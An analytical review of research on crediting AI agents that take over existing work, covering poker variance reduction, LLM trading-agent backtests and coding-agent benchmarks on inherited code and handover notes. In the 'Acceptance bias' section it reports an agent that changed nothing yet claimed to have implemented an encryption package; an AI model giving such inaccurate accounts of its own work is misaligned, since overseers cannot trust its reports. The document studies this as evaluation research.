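AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by about 68%, so about a tenth as many games are needed for the same precision. In a toy version of poker, with a nearly perfect value function and both players' strategies known, the reduction was almost 99.9%. It fell to between 48% and 75% when one player in the toy game bet at random instead, which the value function did not account for. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT worked even better for DeepStack, another poker program.

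The correction can reverse the conclusion. The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals and lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, with a standard error of 88. After the AIVAT correction, the result was an average win of 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm (2026) reanalysed the same hands in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, without access to the probabilities behind Pluribus's choices. In their analysis, an older method that corrects only for the cards reduced the standard error from 88 to just 85.

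Kim and Sandholm also show how to abuse the method. By adjusting the value function after seeing the hands, they "proved" with overwhelming statistical significance both that each of the 14 players had won and that each had lost. The method is guaranteed to be fair only if the evaluator fixes the value function before looking at the results.

### What the method would need outside poker

AIVAT depends on knowing the odds. Everyone knows what is in a deck of cards, but nobody knows what the chance was that share A would rise by 30%. In the running example, the agent moved $10m out of A and finished $3m behind the frozen baseline. How much of that was bad luck depends on how much A could have been expected to rise:

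| Expected return on A | Bad luck | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | −$4m | +$1m |
| 0% | −$3m | $0 |
| +10% | −$2m | −$1m |

The evaluator's forecast determines whether the agent made a good trade. Unlike a mistake in the value function, a mistake in the odds doesn't average out over many trades.

In football, analysts use thousands of earlier shots to estimate the chance that a shot will become a goal, and van Ours used these "expected goals" as a second measure of how well a team had played. But the estimates assume an average player, so a striker who is unusually good at finishing looks lucky. Similarly, a business evaluator who treated every unexpected sale as luck would deny an agent credit for being good at selling.

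The method should work best in a simulated business, because the simulation's designers wrote the odds into the code. The evaluator could get a value function by having a simple caretaker program run the business forward many times from each state. To correct for the agent's own random choices, the evaluator would also need the probability of each choice. These probabilities are harder to get from a language model than from a poker program, because a single order may follow from thousands of randomly chosen words. The evaluator could estimate them by returning the agent to the same moment 100 times and counting how often it places the order. Doing this for every decision would take a lot of computation, but it would be practical for the few that mattered most.

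In a real business, the evaluator can use the correction only for events with known odds. The owner can create such events by randomising. For example, if a company assigns incoming customers to its human staff or its agent by lottery, the evaluator knows each customer's chance of reaching the agent and can correct for an unusually good or bad draw. The evaluator can't correct for the state of the economy, which also affects the result, because no one knows its odds.

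## What do tests of AI trading agents show about credit for returns?

Anyone with the price data can replay a year of the stock market, which is called a backtest. In 2026 several research teams ran AI agents through backtests to find out where their returns came from. The agents earned most of their money by holding shares while the market rose, rather than by picking the right ones. The three most detailed benchmarks all start their agents with cash, so they test takeovers only indirectly.

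### Exposure and alpha

Brinson attribution needs a fund's holdings. A factor regression needs only its daily returns, and estimates how much of them an investor could have earned from a few broad baskets of shares. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, uses this version:

R_t − F_t = α + β₁ Market_t + β₂ Size_t + β₃ Growth_t + β₄ Momentum_t + error_t

R_t is the fund's return on day *t*, and F_t is the return on T-bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. Market_t is the return of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, minus the T-bill return. The other factors are styles: small companies minus the market, growth shares minus the market, and recent winners minus recent losers. Each β is the fund's exposure to a factor, or how strongly the fund moves with it. Alpha (α) is the average return that the exposures don't explain.

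Suppose the market falls 18.6% in a year, T-bills pay nothing, and a fund keeps half its money in the index and half in cash. The fund loses 9.3%, half as much as the market. Its market exposure of 0.5 explains the whole difference, so its alpha is zero.

Like Brinson attribution, alpha doesn't depend on who bought the shares. If the fund in our running example has a market exposure of 1 and no style exposure, and cash again earns nothing, its alpha equals its active return of 4 points, and the untouched holdings' alpha is 7 points.

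### 91 runs without a significant alpha

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three periods of the American stock market. After every fifth trading day, the agent receives prices, indicators, recent headlines and its own portfolio, and returns a list of orders. It can hold shares in up to 10 of 56 large companies and pays realistic trading costs. Wang tested six small and mid-size models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in 91 runs.

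| Period | S&P 500 fund | Models' average returns | Trend-following rule | Agents' average share in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 rally | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% | 57% |
| 2022 bear market | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% | 44% |
| 2020 crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% | 49% |

All six models beat the market in 2022, but mainly because they held so much cash. Their timing in 2020 was poor. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak, 14% at the March low, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

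In the median run, market and style exposure made up 78% of the return. This calculation uses absolute values, so for a run that gained 6% from exposure and lost 2% through negative alpha, the exposure share would be 75%.

No run had a significant alpha, but this is weak evidence against skill. One run's alpha typically had a standard error of 7.2 points a year, so only an agent that beat the return explained by its exposures by about 14 points a year would have stood out. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so useful skill in these models is unlikely.

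Two runs of the same model in the same period with different random seeds (the numbers that set each run's random choices) had returns 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a single run can't rank most of them. Repeating a run with the same seed also changed the return, by 5.4 points on average, although Wang had made small changes to the code between some of these runs.

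The agents were better at following instructions. In a smaller study, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash when market conditions were uncertain or poor. The share of its portfolio in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, and its largest drop from a peak shrank by 9.4 percentage points. Credit for the smaller drop belongs to whoever wrote the rule. After a takeover, that could be the predecessor, if the successor inherits its instructions as well as its portfolio.

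### Would a random share have done as well?

Testing individual trades provides more data than testing a year's return, because a run can contain hundreds of decisions. Wang replaced the share in each of the 9,101 buys and sells with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and direction the same, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill should average the 50th percentile of these random versions, and the agents averaged the 54th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, so there was no clear evidence of skill. The shares the agents sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days.

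This test suits takeovers better than the regression because it gives a successor no credit for shares it never traded, but it misses choices between sectors. In our running fund, the agent sold A, which rose 30% while A's sector rose 20%. If the average share did as well as the sector, the sale gave up 10 points more than a random sale from that sector would have. B matched its own sector. On a $10m trade, the test would detect $1m of the $3m loss. The other $2m came from moving money between sectors.

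### Early news and remembered prices

A backtest can overstate an agent's returns by giving it news before the news was published. Wang showed this with a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, which let the rule use evening headlines to trade at that afternoon's closing price, it earned 0.32% per trade. When the rule received each headline at its minute of publication and traded at the next market opening, it lost 0.07% per trade.

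To check for such leaks, Wang's program replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and replays the agent's recorded orders. If anything the agent saw before that day changes, information from the future has leaked. Wang planted 48 leaks to test the check. It missed 12 with the program's original choice of days, but caught all 48 when the chosen days were days when the agent made decisions.

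A model's memory of past share moves is harder to remove. Without being given any data, GPT-5.6 Luna recalled how individual shares moved in 2022, and its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Wang therefore ran each period both with real names and with disguised companies and dates. Real names made the agents hold more stock but didn't improve their choice of stocks.

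Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect with Chinese shares in *From Knowing to Doing*. When one model was given only price data and the real stock codes, it praised a "defensive blue-chip". When the researchers hid the codes but left the numbers unchanged, it declined to trade in all 25 trials.

### Rankings by return and by selection

Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, KTD-Fin, uses an agent's holdings to measure how well it selects shares. Every day it estimates what each share would have returned given its style, and ε_i is the actual return minus that estimate. An agent's selection alpha is the sum of w_i × ε_i over its shares, where w_i is the share's weight. They tested ten models on data from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates disguised. An index of 300 large Chinese companies rose 36.9% over that period.

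| Model | Return, median run | Market and style, average | Selection alpha, average | Total, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3 | +71.0 | −0.7 | +70.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3 | +51.8 | −14.9 | +36.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0 | +58.0 | −4.7 | +53.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8 | +51.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3 | +56.0 | −7.4 | +48.6 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9 | +47.0 | −13.7 | +33.3 |
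| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3 | +61.9 | −38.5 | +23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4 | +61.6 | −43.0 | +18.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | +67.0 | −61.9 | +5.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | +54.1 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

The rankings by return and by selection alpha have a correlation of 0.83 and the same last four places. Zhu and colleagues write that ranking by selection alpha "diverges sharply" from ranking by return, which is true near the top, where Claude Opus 4.7 moves from fourth to first and GPT-5.5 from second to sixth. Part of GPT-5.5's fall comes from the switch from the median run to the average, since it ranks fifth by average return.

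In the table, exposure explains why nearly all the agents made money, but selection explains most of the difference between them, since it varies by 78 points while exposure varies by about 24. The effect of exposure matters to an owner deciding whether to use an agent at all, and the effect of selection matters to one choosing between agents.

### The same evidence, a different builder

*OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two kinds of agent. Analysts score shares from the S&P 500, and a builder turns the scores into a portfolio. The researchers saved the analysts' scores and gave the same ones to five builders. They also included a simple rule that puts equal amounts into the top-scoring shares. Each builder bought once, in March 2026, and held for two months.

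| Builder | Return with DeepSeek-V3.2 analysts | Return with GPT-5 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts, no AI | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Cai and colleagues concluded that the analysts mattered more than the builder. Changing the analysts moved an AI builder's return by 6.2 points on average, while changing the AI builder moved it by about 3.7. But much of the effect comes from the interaction between analysts and builder. Starting from the equal-amounts rule with DeepSeek's analysis, switching only to the GPT-5 builder lowered the return by 1.0 point, and switching only to GPT-5's analysis lowered it by 0.8. Switching both raised it by 4.5, which is 6.3 points more than the sum of the separate changes.

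This result comes from one purchase date and one two-month market period, and the builders' ranking was unstable. GPT-5 fell from first among the AI builders to last when they traded every day using DeepSeek's analysis. The method is more useful than the ranking because it holds one party's work fixed while the other party changes, which a takeover test must also do.

### Evidence of real skill

*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) reports the strongest positive result for a language model. From April 2025 to January 2026, a model searched the web and scored about 1,000 large American companies every trading day. A portfolio of its top 20, updated daily, gained about 50%, against 26% for the index. Its alpha was 0.184% a day (t-statistic 2.46), and trading costs would have taken less than a tenth of that alpha. The model made each prediction before the market opened, so neither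 leaked future news nor memory of the outcomes can explain the result.

The skill was narrow, since adding more shares quickly diluted the alpha and the lowest-scoring shares did no worse than the market. The test was also short, covering nine months of a rising market. Still, the result is compatible with Wang's, because Wang's agents couldn't search the web, saw at most three headlines per company, and chose among 56 of the world's most closely watched companies.

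Other tests are less encouraging. In *CLQT*, Qu and Chen (2026) ran a year-long backtest and four weeks of live trading with simulated money, and found that agents did not clearly beat the index after costs. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months of trading for users by two fleets of agents, neither of which showed an ability to predict which way prices would move.

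Qu and Chen also found that agents' portfolios often did not match the agents' written analysis. So a successor's written reasons for keeping A are good evidence of its judgement only if its trades usually follow its notes.

### Who starts with somebody else's shares?

None of the three main benchmarks has an agent take over an existing portfolio. Wang's agents start with $100,000, Zhu and colleagues' with 1 million yuan, and Cai and colleagues' with $1 million. In Chen and Pu's test, the portfolio is new every day. After the first few trades, an agent in a backtest has old holdings to manage, but it chose them itself.

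A Stanford-led study of about 3,300 American mutual funds comes closest to testing a takeover. Walsh (2025) reports in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* that an "AI analyst" adjusted each human manager's portfolio every quarter from 1990 to 2020, while keeping features such as its risk level. The adjustments added an average of $17.1m a quarter to the fund's actual returns. The baseline is therefore what the manager actually earned, which is normally the hardest baseline to find.

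But the portfolio was reset to the manager's own holdings each quarter, so the AI's earlier choices never carried over. The AI was also a conventional statistical model (a random forest, according to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025)), not a language-model agent. And it used a modern technique in markets where nobody else did. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, told Walsh that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor had the tool. The AI did just as well when the researchers let it build its own portfolio, so starting from the manager's holdings seems neither to have helped nor to have hurt it.

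### A proposal: one portfolio, several successors

Wang's benchmark could test takeovers with a few changes. The following design is an untested proposal:

1. Choose a random decision date from one of the recorded runs, and copy the portfolio the agent held that day. The 91 runs contain almost 4,400 such dates.
2. Give the copy to several successors, and run each one several times to the end of the period.
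3. Over the same days, run the untouched holdings, the trend-following rule, and the predecessor itself.
4. Run each successor again from the same amount in cash.

Step 3 provides the frozen baseline, a replacement baseline and the result of keeping the predecessor. Step 4 shows whether the inheritance helped. Choosing the dates at random guards against regression to the mean. With 20 portfolios, four successors and three runs of each, the test would need roughly three times as many model calls as Wang's main study.

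To adapt the regression to a successor, the evaluator should subtract the untouched portfolio's daily return from the successor's and regress the difference on the same factors. The resulting alpha is exactly the successor's alpha minus the untouched portfolio's, which is 4 − 7 = −3 points for our running fund. Because a successor can only sell what it holds, the random-choice test should compare its sales with random sales of other inherited shares, not with random shares from the whole market.

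Wu, Cai and Wang (2026), in *MemTrial*, show how much it helps to compare results from the same days when evaluating agents that learn lessons from past trades. When they credited each lesson with the results of the decisions that used it, the credit correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the return of an equal-weight portfolio. When they compared versions of the same decision with and without the lesson, the correlation was close to zero.

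Something close to swapping the decision-maker has also been tried. In *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that a team of nine agents received during five months of simulated-money trading, then gave the same data to a single model. The single model traded more and lost 1.35 points against the market over five days, while the team showed no significant loss.

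A further variation would test whether agents treat inherited shares differently from shares they bought themselves. The evaluator could tell the successor in half the runs that it had bought the shares, and in the other half that a predecessor had. The holdings, prices and news would be identical, so any consistent difference in what the successor sold would come from what it was told about who bought the shares.

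The design would still cover only three stretches of one country's market, two of which the models may remember.

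## How much of a coding agent's result comes from the code it starts with?

The test proposed for trading agents would give several successors the same portfolio. Researchers who study coding agents have mostly kept the agent the same and changed the code it inherits instead, which shows how much that code affects the agent's success.

### One agent, two starting points

*SWE-Residual* uses this paired design, in which the agent attempts each task twice and only the starting code differs. The evaluator then runs tests that the agent never sees. Some check the requested new behaviour, and others check that older features still work. An attempt usually counts as a success only if the code passes all of them.

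Let Y_i(S) be 1 if the agent completes task *i* from starting code S, and 0 if it doesn't. Over *n* tasks:

effect of the inheritance = (1/n) × Σ_i [Y_i(inherited code) − Y_i(reference code)]

If an agent completes 60% of tasks when starting from the reference code and 40% when starting from the inherited code, the effect of the inherited code is −20 percentage points. Task difficulty cancels out because the agent attempts every task from both starting points. Luck cancels out only on average, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

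The formula measures how the inherited code affected the agent's result. To measure the agent's own contribution, an evaluator still needs the frozen baseline, which here means the test results of the inherited code with no further edits. The measured effect also depends on the reference code. Some researchers use code on which nobody has started the task. Others use code written by human developers, so their results compare agent-written and human-written code as starting points.

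### Work that only looks finished

*SWE-Residual* uses untouched code as its reference. Li and colleagues took the 198 inherited states from failed attempts by three AI predecessors at 111 tasks. The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, DeepSWE (long programming tasks) and Terminal-Bench (tasks that involve a whole computer). The successor received no indication that the earlier attempt had failed.

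These are the results for DeepSWE, in percent:

| Successor | Success from a clean start | Success from inherited work | Failed runs that ended with the same tests failing | Predecessor's lines kept in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 58.9 | 91.1 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 72.0 | 86.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 76.8 | 97.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 78.9 | 95.7 |
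| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 88.2 | 98.6 |

Starting from inherited code lowered success by 20.6 to 53.5 points, and Qwen-3.8-Flash rose from last place to second. On Terminal-Bench, success fell by 20.6 to 34.9 points and GPT-6-Sol ranked first from both starting points, though that half of the benchmark has only 33 states.

Every inherited state fails if nobody touches it, so the frozen baseline has a success rate of zero. GPT-6-Sol therefore raised the success rate of the work it inherited by 33.5 points, but inheriting that work lowered the agent's success rate by 32 points compared with starting afresh. An owner can use the 33.5-point gain to judge whether the agent was useful after the handover, and the 32-point reduction to decide whether to hand over the old attempt at all.

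Scoring by the share of tests passed would hide all this, because the median DeepSWE state already passes 98.4% of them. Suppose a task has 125 hidden tests. The original code passes 80, the predecessor raises this to 123, and the successor submits the work unchanged. The successor would score 98.4%, although 80 of those passes came from the original developers and 43 from the predecessor.

### Acceptance bias

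The successors could usually have passed the tests that the inherited code failed, since they passed 73% to 88% of them from a clean start. From the inherited code, they passed only 14% to 48%. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that the agent judges what remains to be done by the inherited work rather than by the request. Every successor inspected the earlier changes, and none discarded all of them. Successors often opened files that the predecessor should have changed but hadn't, yet they edited such files in only 7% to 15% of runs, compared with 41% to 48% from a clean start.

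In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited code for an encryption package that failed 11 hidden tests, all of which the agent had passed when it wrote the package from scratch. The agent ran the package's own tests, which passed, and submitted the code without changing any files. It still reported, "I have implemented the requested encryption package," so an evaluator can't rely on an agent's own account of what it contributed.

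For three of the agents, runs that kept more of the inherited code had success rates 14 to 23 points lower. This doesn't prove that discarding code helps, because an agent that finds a fault has to change some lines to fix it. Accepting the inherited code also doesn't explain every failure, since GPT-6-Sol identified a defect in the earlier work and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues sampled. Three other agents each did so in at most 2 of 30.

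*SWE-Residual* contains only failed attempts, so its gaps overstate the cost of an average handover. Suppose GPT-6-Sol always leaves correct work alone and could complete 90% of the predecessor's successful tasks from a clean start. If a share *q* of the submitted work is correct, inheriting it is better when:

q + 0.335 × (1 − q) > 0.9q + 0.656 × (1 − q)

This requires *q* to be above about 76%. The 90% is a guess, and the true threshold may be higher, since Li and colleagues cite another benchmark on which agents often made unnecessary changes to working code. The threshold also doesn't include the time that good inherited code saves.

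### Building on the agent's own fixes

A successor often gets a new request for code that somebody has already changed, rather than an old task to finish. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 chains of related bugs, 304 bugs in all, from 54 Python projects. In one mode, the agent starts each bug with the developers' fixes for all the earlier bugs in the chain already installed. In the sequential mode, it works on top of its own earlier fixes, right or wrong, with no memory of making them.

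Across seven models and three ways of managing long conversations, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs from the correct code and 36.5% from their own. All 21 combinations did worse in the sequential mode. Results for GPT-5.5 show how the gap grows along the chain:

| Bug's place in the chain | Fixed, starting from the developers' code | Fixed, starting from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61.2% | 62.5% |
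| Second | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third | 75.9% | 28.2% |

The first row checks the method. The agent hasn't changed anything yet, so the two rates should be about equal, and they are. GPT-5.5 fixed more of the later bugs when it started from the developers' code, so those bugs are not harder in themselves.

Jin and colleagues call a bug a "chain error" if an agent fixes it when starting from the correct code but not when starting from its own. In the simplest of the three setups, chain errors made up 318 (48%) of the 663 failures on second and third bugs. Some of the 318 are probably due to chance, because an agent may fail a bug on its second attempt whatever code it starts with. A fairer count would subtract the bugs that the agent fixed only when it started from its own code.

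Where the researchers could trace a chain error to a particular file, the agent had usually changed too little rather than too much. In one example, the developers' fix changed five files, while the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. The agent fixed the next bug correctly, but a test still failed because it relied on the missing changes.

Calling this a mistake seems harsh, because the first bug report didn't ask for those changes. The developers may have known where the project was heading, and later tests fit the code they wrote. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements nobody could infer from the earlier reports. Their comparison therefore measures the harm from both bad work and departing from the developers' design.

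The choice of chains also makes the average gap larger. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of the bugs when it started from the correct code. This sensibly excludes bugs that are too hard for any agent, but those bugs would have shown no gap and so would have lowered the average.

*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66% of requests when each began from the developers' code, and 44% when its own changes accumulated. But in the second setting the agent also kept its earlier conversation, and in 20 of its 45 failures it worked on an earlier request instead of the current one, which bad inherited code can't explain. In *ChainSWE*, which tested memory separately, keeping the conversation made almost no difference on average.

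### When does a failure belong to the agent?

A later change can correctly break an earlier test, even if the first change was perfect. If one request asks a program to sort names by surname and a later one asks it to sort by first name, the first request's test should fail after the second change. An evaluator who ran both tests on the final code would wrongly report a regression, meaning that a working feature had broken.

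*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* introduced a benchmark called SWE-Maintain that removes such conflicts in advance. It contains 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. The researchers certified each sequence as follows:

1. For each change, check that the new tests fail before the developers' patch and pass after it.
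2. Apply the three developer patches in order, and after each one run the tests for that change and all earlier changes.
3. Retire any test that a later change deliberately makes obsolete, which happened for six of the third changes.
4. Keep the sequence only if all the remaining tests pass at every step.

Certification shows that code can pass all the tests together. So if an earlier test fails after the agent has made its own version of the changes, the cause must be the agent's code, not a conflict in the project's history. But the agent isn't always at fault. About 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched interfaces, and a sensible agent might choose different names than the developers did. In another 28%, the agent had produced no valid change, so it had left work undone rather than broken something.

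The researchers ran five coding systems, each with two language models, and compared 1,996 pairs of runs on second and third tasks. In each pair, one run started from the developers' earlier changes and the other from the agent's own. The success rate on the new task was about 46% with the developers' changes and 40% with the agent's, a loss of 5.6 points. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the loss.

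The loss is much smaller than in *ChainSWE*, partly because only the new task's tests count toward it. It rises to 14.0 points if the earlier tests must pass too. *ChainSWE* also selected bugs whose fixes overlap, while 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain don't depend on the earlier ones.

The researchers then divided the pairs by the condition of the agent's starting code. The differences below are in percentage points.

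| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | New and earlier tests all pass, from developers' code | The same, from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 |
| Passes earlier tests, and next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | −1.1 |

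Agents completed only about 43% of the first tasks, so many broken starts are to be expected. The 1.9% in the second row is a poor measure of the successor, because nobody asked it to repair the earlier failures and it couldn't see the tests that would have revealed them. Its 7.6-point loss on the new task is better evidence that inherited failures hinder later work. In one project, an agent split text into lines incorrectly, then copied the faulty logic into its next change and failed that task too.

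When the inherited code passed the earlier tests and the next task wasn't already solved, agents did about as well as when they started from the developers' code. They also used about the same amount of computation, with a median difference of about 3% in tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) across the 325 pairs in which both runs passed everything.

In a real handover, an evaluator can avoid blaming the successor for old failures by running the same tests at the handover and at the end. If a test passed before and fails now, the successor broke something, unless a later request called for the change. If it failed before and passes now, the successor fixed something. If it failed both times, the successor didn't fix a failure it inherited. Whether that counts against the successor depends on what the owner asked for and which tests the successor could see.

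### Longer sequences of work

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), originally called *EvoClaw*, uses larger tasks. It groups the changes in seven software projects into 98 milestones, each with one main goal, such as a new feature. Agents scored above 80% when they started each milestone from the developers' code, but the best score was 38% when they built on their own work.

These scores give partial credit. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision falls when existing features break:

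precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a milestone requires 17 new tests, which is about average, and the agent passes them all. If 17 older tests fail because of an earlier mistake, its precision is 18/35, or 51%, and its score is 68%. The same mistake can lower the score at every later milestone until somebody fixes it. The 38% therefore probably includes some faults many times, so an owner can't use it to work out how many new faults the agent introduced.

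In the continuous runs, the agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, but precision stopped improving as old faults accumulated. In one project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% on continuous work. This comparison is less clean than the one in SWE-Maintain, because the continuous agent also worked through a long session in which the software repeatedly compressed the agent's conversation.

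In *EvoClaw*, a blog post about the benchmark, Deng and Chen project that even the strongest agent would level off at about 45%. This projection deserves some caution because they fitted the curve y = a(1 − e^(−bx)), which always levels off at *a*. The data can determine how high the ceiling is and how soon the curve approaches it, but the choice of curve assumes that a ceiling exists.

### Broken code or bad code?

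Inherited code can make a successor's job harder because it's already wrong, or because it works but is difficult to extend. Software engineers call the second problem code debt. An owner should respond to wrong code by running more tests before accepting a change, and to code debt by asking for simpler code.

SWE-Maintain provides the best evidence that most of the disadvantage comes from incorrect code, since the disadvantage nearly vanished when the earlier tests passed. The paper reports that its result rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point, but this applies only to the stricter measure, which also requires the earlier tests to keep passing. For the new task alone, the 95% interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6 points, so a modest amount of code debt remains possible.

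Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a larger effect from the starting code. They removed the contents of some functions from existing software and asked agents to rewrite them. They kept the agents' versions that passed all the existing tests and didn't already solve the next task. Each agent then attempted that task once starting from its own version and once from the human one. The success rate was lower on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. It was higher in three and equal in one. Across all the models, the outcome of 454 tasks differed between the two versions, and in 64% of those the agent succeeded only on the human code.

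The human version may have had an unfair advantage because it comes from public projects that the models could have seen in training. SWE-Maintain has the same weakness, yet the agents it tested did about as well on their own code as on human code when their own code had passed the earlier tests. The size of the changes may explain more of the disagreement. The typical developer patch in SWE-Maintain changes 17 lines in one file, which leaves little room for an agent to do the job badly and still pass. Patel and colleagues found their largest drop on a benchmark where agents had to rewrite between five and six functions on average.

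Agents seem to write untidier code than humans. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) compared agents' code with 473 human repositories and found it about twice as verbose and twice as "eroded", which roughly means that more of its complexity is in a few overgrown functions. Erosion increased over time in 77% of the agents' projects and 53% of the human ones. But the agents and the humans were building different things, and the comparison doesn't show that untidy code makes a successor fail.

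In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested how starting code affects an agent by making six pairs of codebases that behave the same but differ in tidiness. In one pair, an automatic checker found 94 problems in the clean version and 2,825 in the messy one. Claude Code attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version. It succeeded equally often on both, but on the clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. The study covered only one agent with one model, but it suggests that untidy code mainly increases the work an agent does to complete a task.

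Patel and colleagues found that standard measures of complexity mostly did not predict which tasks an agent would fail only when starting from agent-written code. The clearest predictors were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. These differences affect what the program does, but the existing tests had missed them.

In one case from SWE-Maintain, the two explanations are hard to separate. The first task was to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developers defined some missing names once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code in the project relied on the missing names, and 8 of 10 tests then failed in the agent's version. The failures could mean that the agent's code was harder to extend, or that it had been incomplete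 all along and no test had caught it.

On this evidence, most of the measured harm comes from code that does the wrong thing, including some that passes every test available at the handover. A successor's owner would probably gain more from better tests than from generally tidying the code. But *Beyond Isolated Tasks* found that technical debt built up even while agents completed their requests, and the harm from that debt may only appear after more changes than these experiments include.

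### What hidden tests and short histories leave out

SWE-Maintain stops after three tasks and no chain in *ChainSWE* has more than five, while a codebase that a company has maintained for ten years has been through thousands of changes. In SWE-Maintain, the average loss on the new task grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. This trend can't reliably predict the loss on the hundredth task, because an agent might repair old faults along the way or reach a point where little works.

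The projects in SWE-Maintain are also small. The median project has 1,744 lines of Python, which an agent could read in full before changing anything. In a codebase of a million lines, the agent would have to guess which parts matter, and misleading or badly organised code might do more harm.

All the success rates here depend on hidden tests, which can miss slow code, security holes and features that nobody thought to check. They can also reject a correct solution that uses a different name from the one in the tests. Hiding the tests makes the successor's job harder than it often is in practice, since a company would normally hand over its test suite with the code. An agent that could run the earlier tests might notice an inherited failure and repair it before building on it.

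In *ChainSWE* and SWE-Maintain, the agent inherits its own work, so a weak agent is at a disadvantage both as predecessor and as successor. *SWE-Residual* separates the two roles, and all five successors did worse whichever of the three predecessors had done the earlier work. But all three predecessors were AI agents, so the results may not apply to an agent that takes over a person's unfinished work.

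## How much depends on the notes and history the predecessor leaves?

An agent that takes over a project inherits the work, such as files or shares, and usually some record of how the predecessor did it. The record may be a complete log, a page of notes, or a conversation that the successor continues as if it were its own. The coding experiments described so far mainly varied the files, but other experiments have kept the files the same and varied the record.

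The frozen baseline ignores the record, because notes do nothing to a position that nobody touches. Any benefit from good notes therefore counts as the successor's contribution. Suppose the predecessor in our running example had left a note explaining why it expected A to rise, and the note persuaded the agent not to sell. The agent's contribution would have been zero instead of −$3m, and the agent would have looked better because of something the predecessor wrote. An evaluator can measure this benefit by giving the same agent the same work twice:

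effect of the record = result with the work and its record − result with the work alone

### What a successor has to rediscover

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, made this comparison with 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real problems reported in open-source software. A Qwen model started each task. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. Some runs never reached the third point, so there were 181 handovers. At each one, the successor got the same files with one of four records:

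- nothing beyond the files
- the full log of the predecessor's commands, their output and its edits
- a summary in ordinary prose
- structured notes with fixed fields, such as the files changed, the last test result and what remained uncertain

There were 2,172 runs across three successors (Qwen, Gemma and Devstral). Any record reduced the median number of events, meaning the agent's actions and the responses to them, by 20% to 59%. It also reduced the total text the successor had to process by 42% to 63%. The full log made the first prompt about 12 times as long but still reduced the total text, because the successor explored less. These figures don't include the work of writing the notes.

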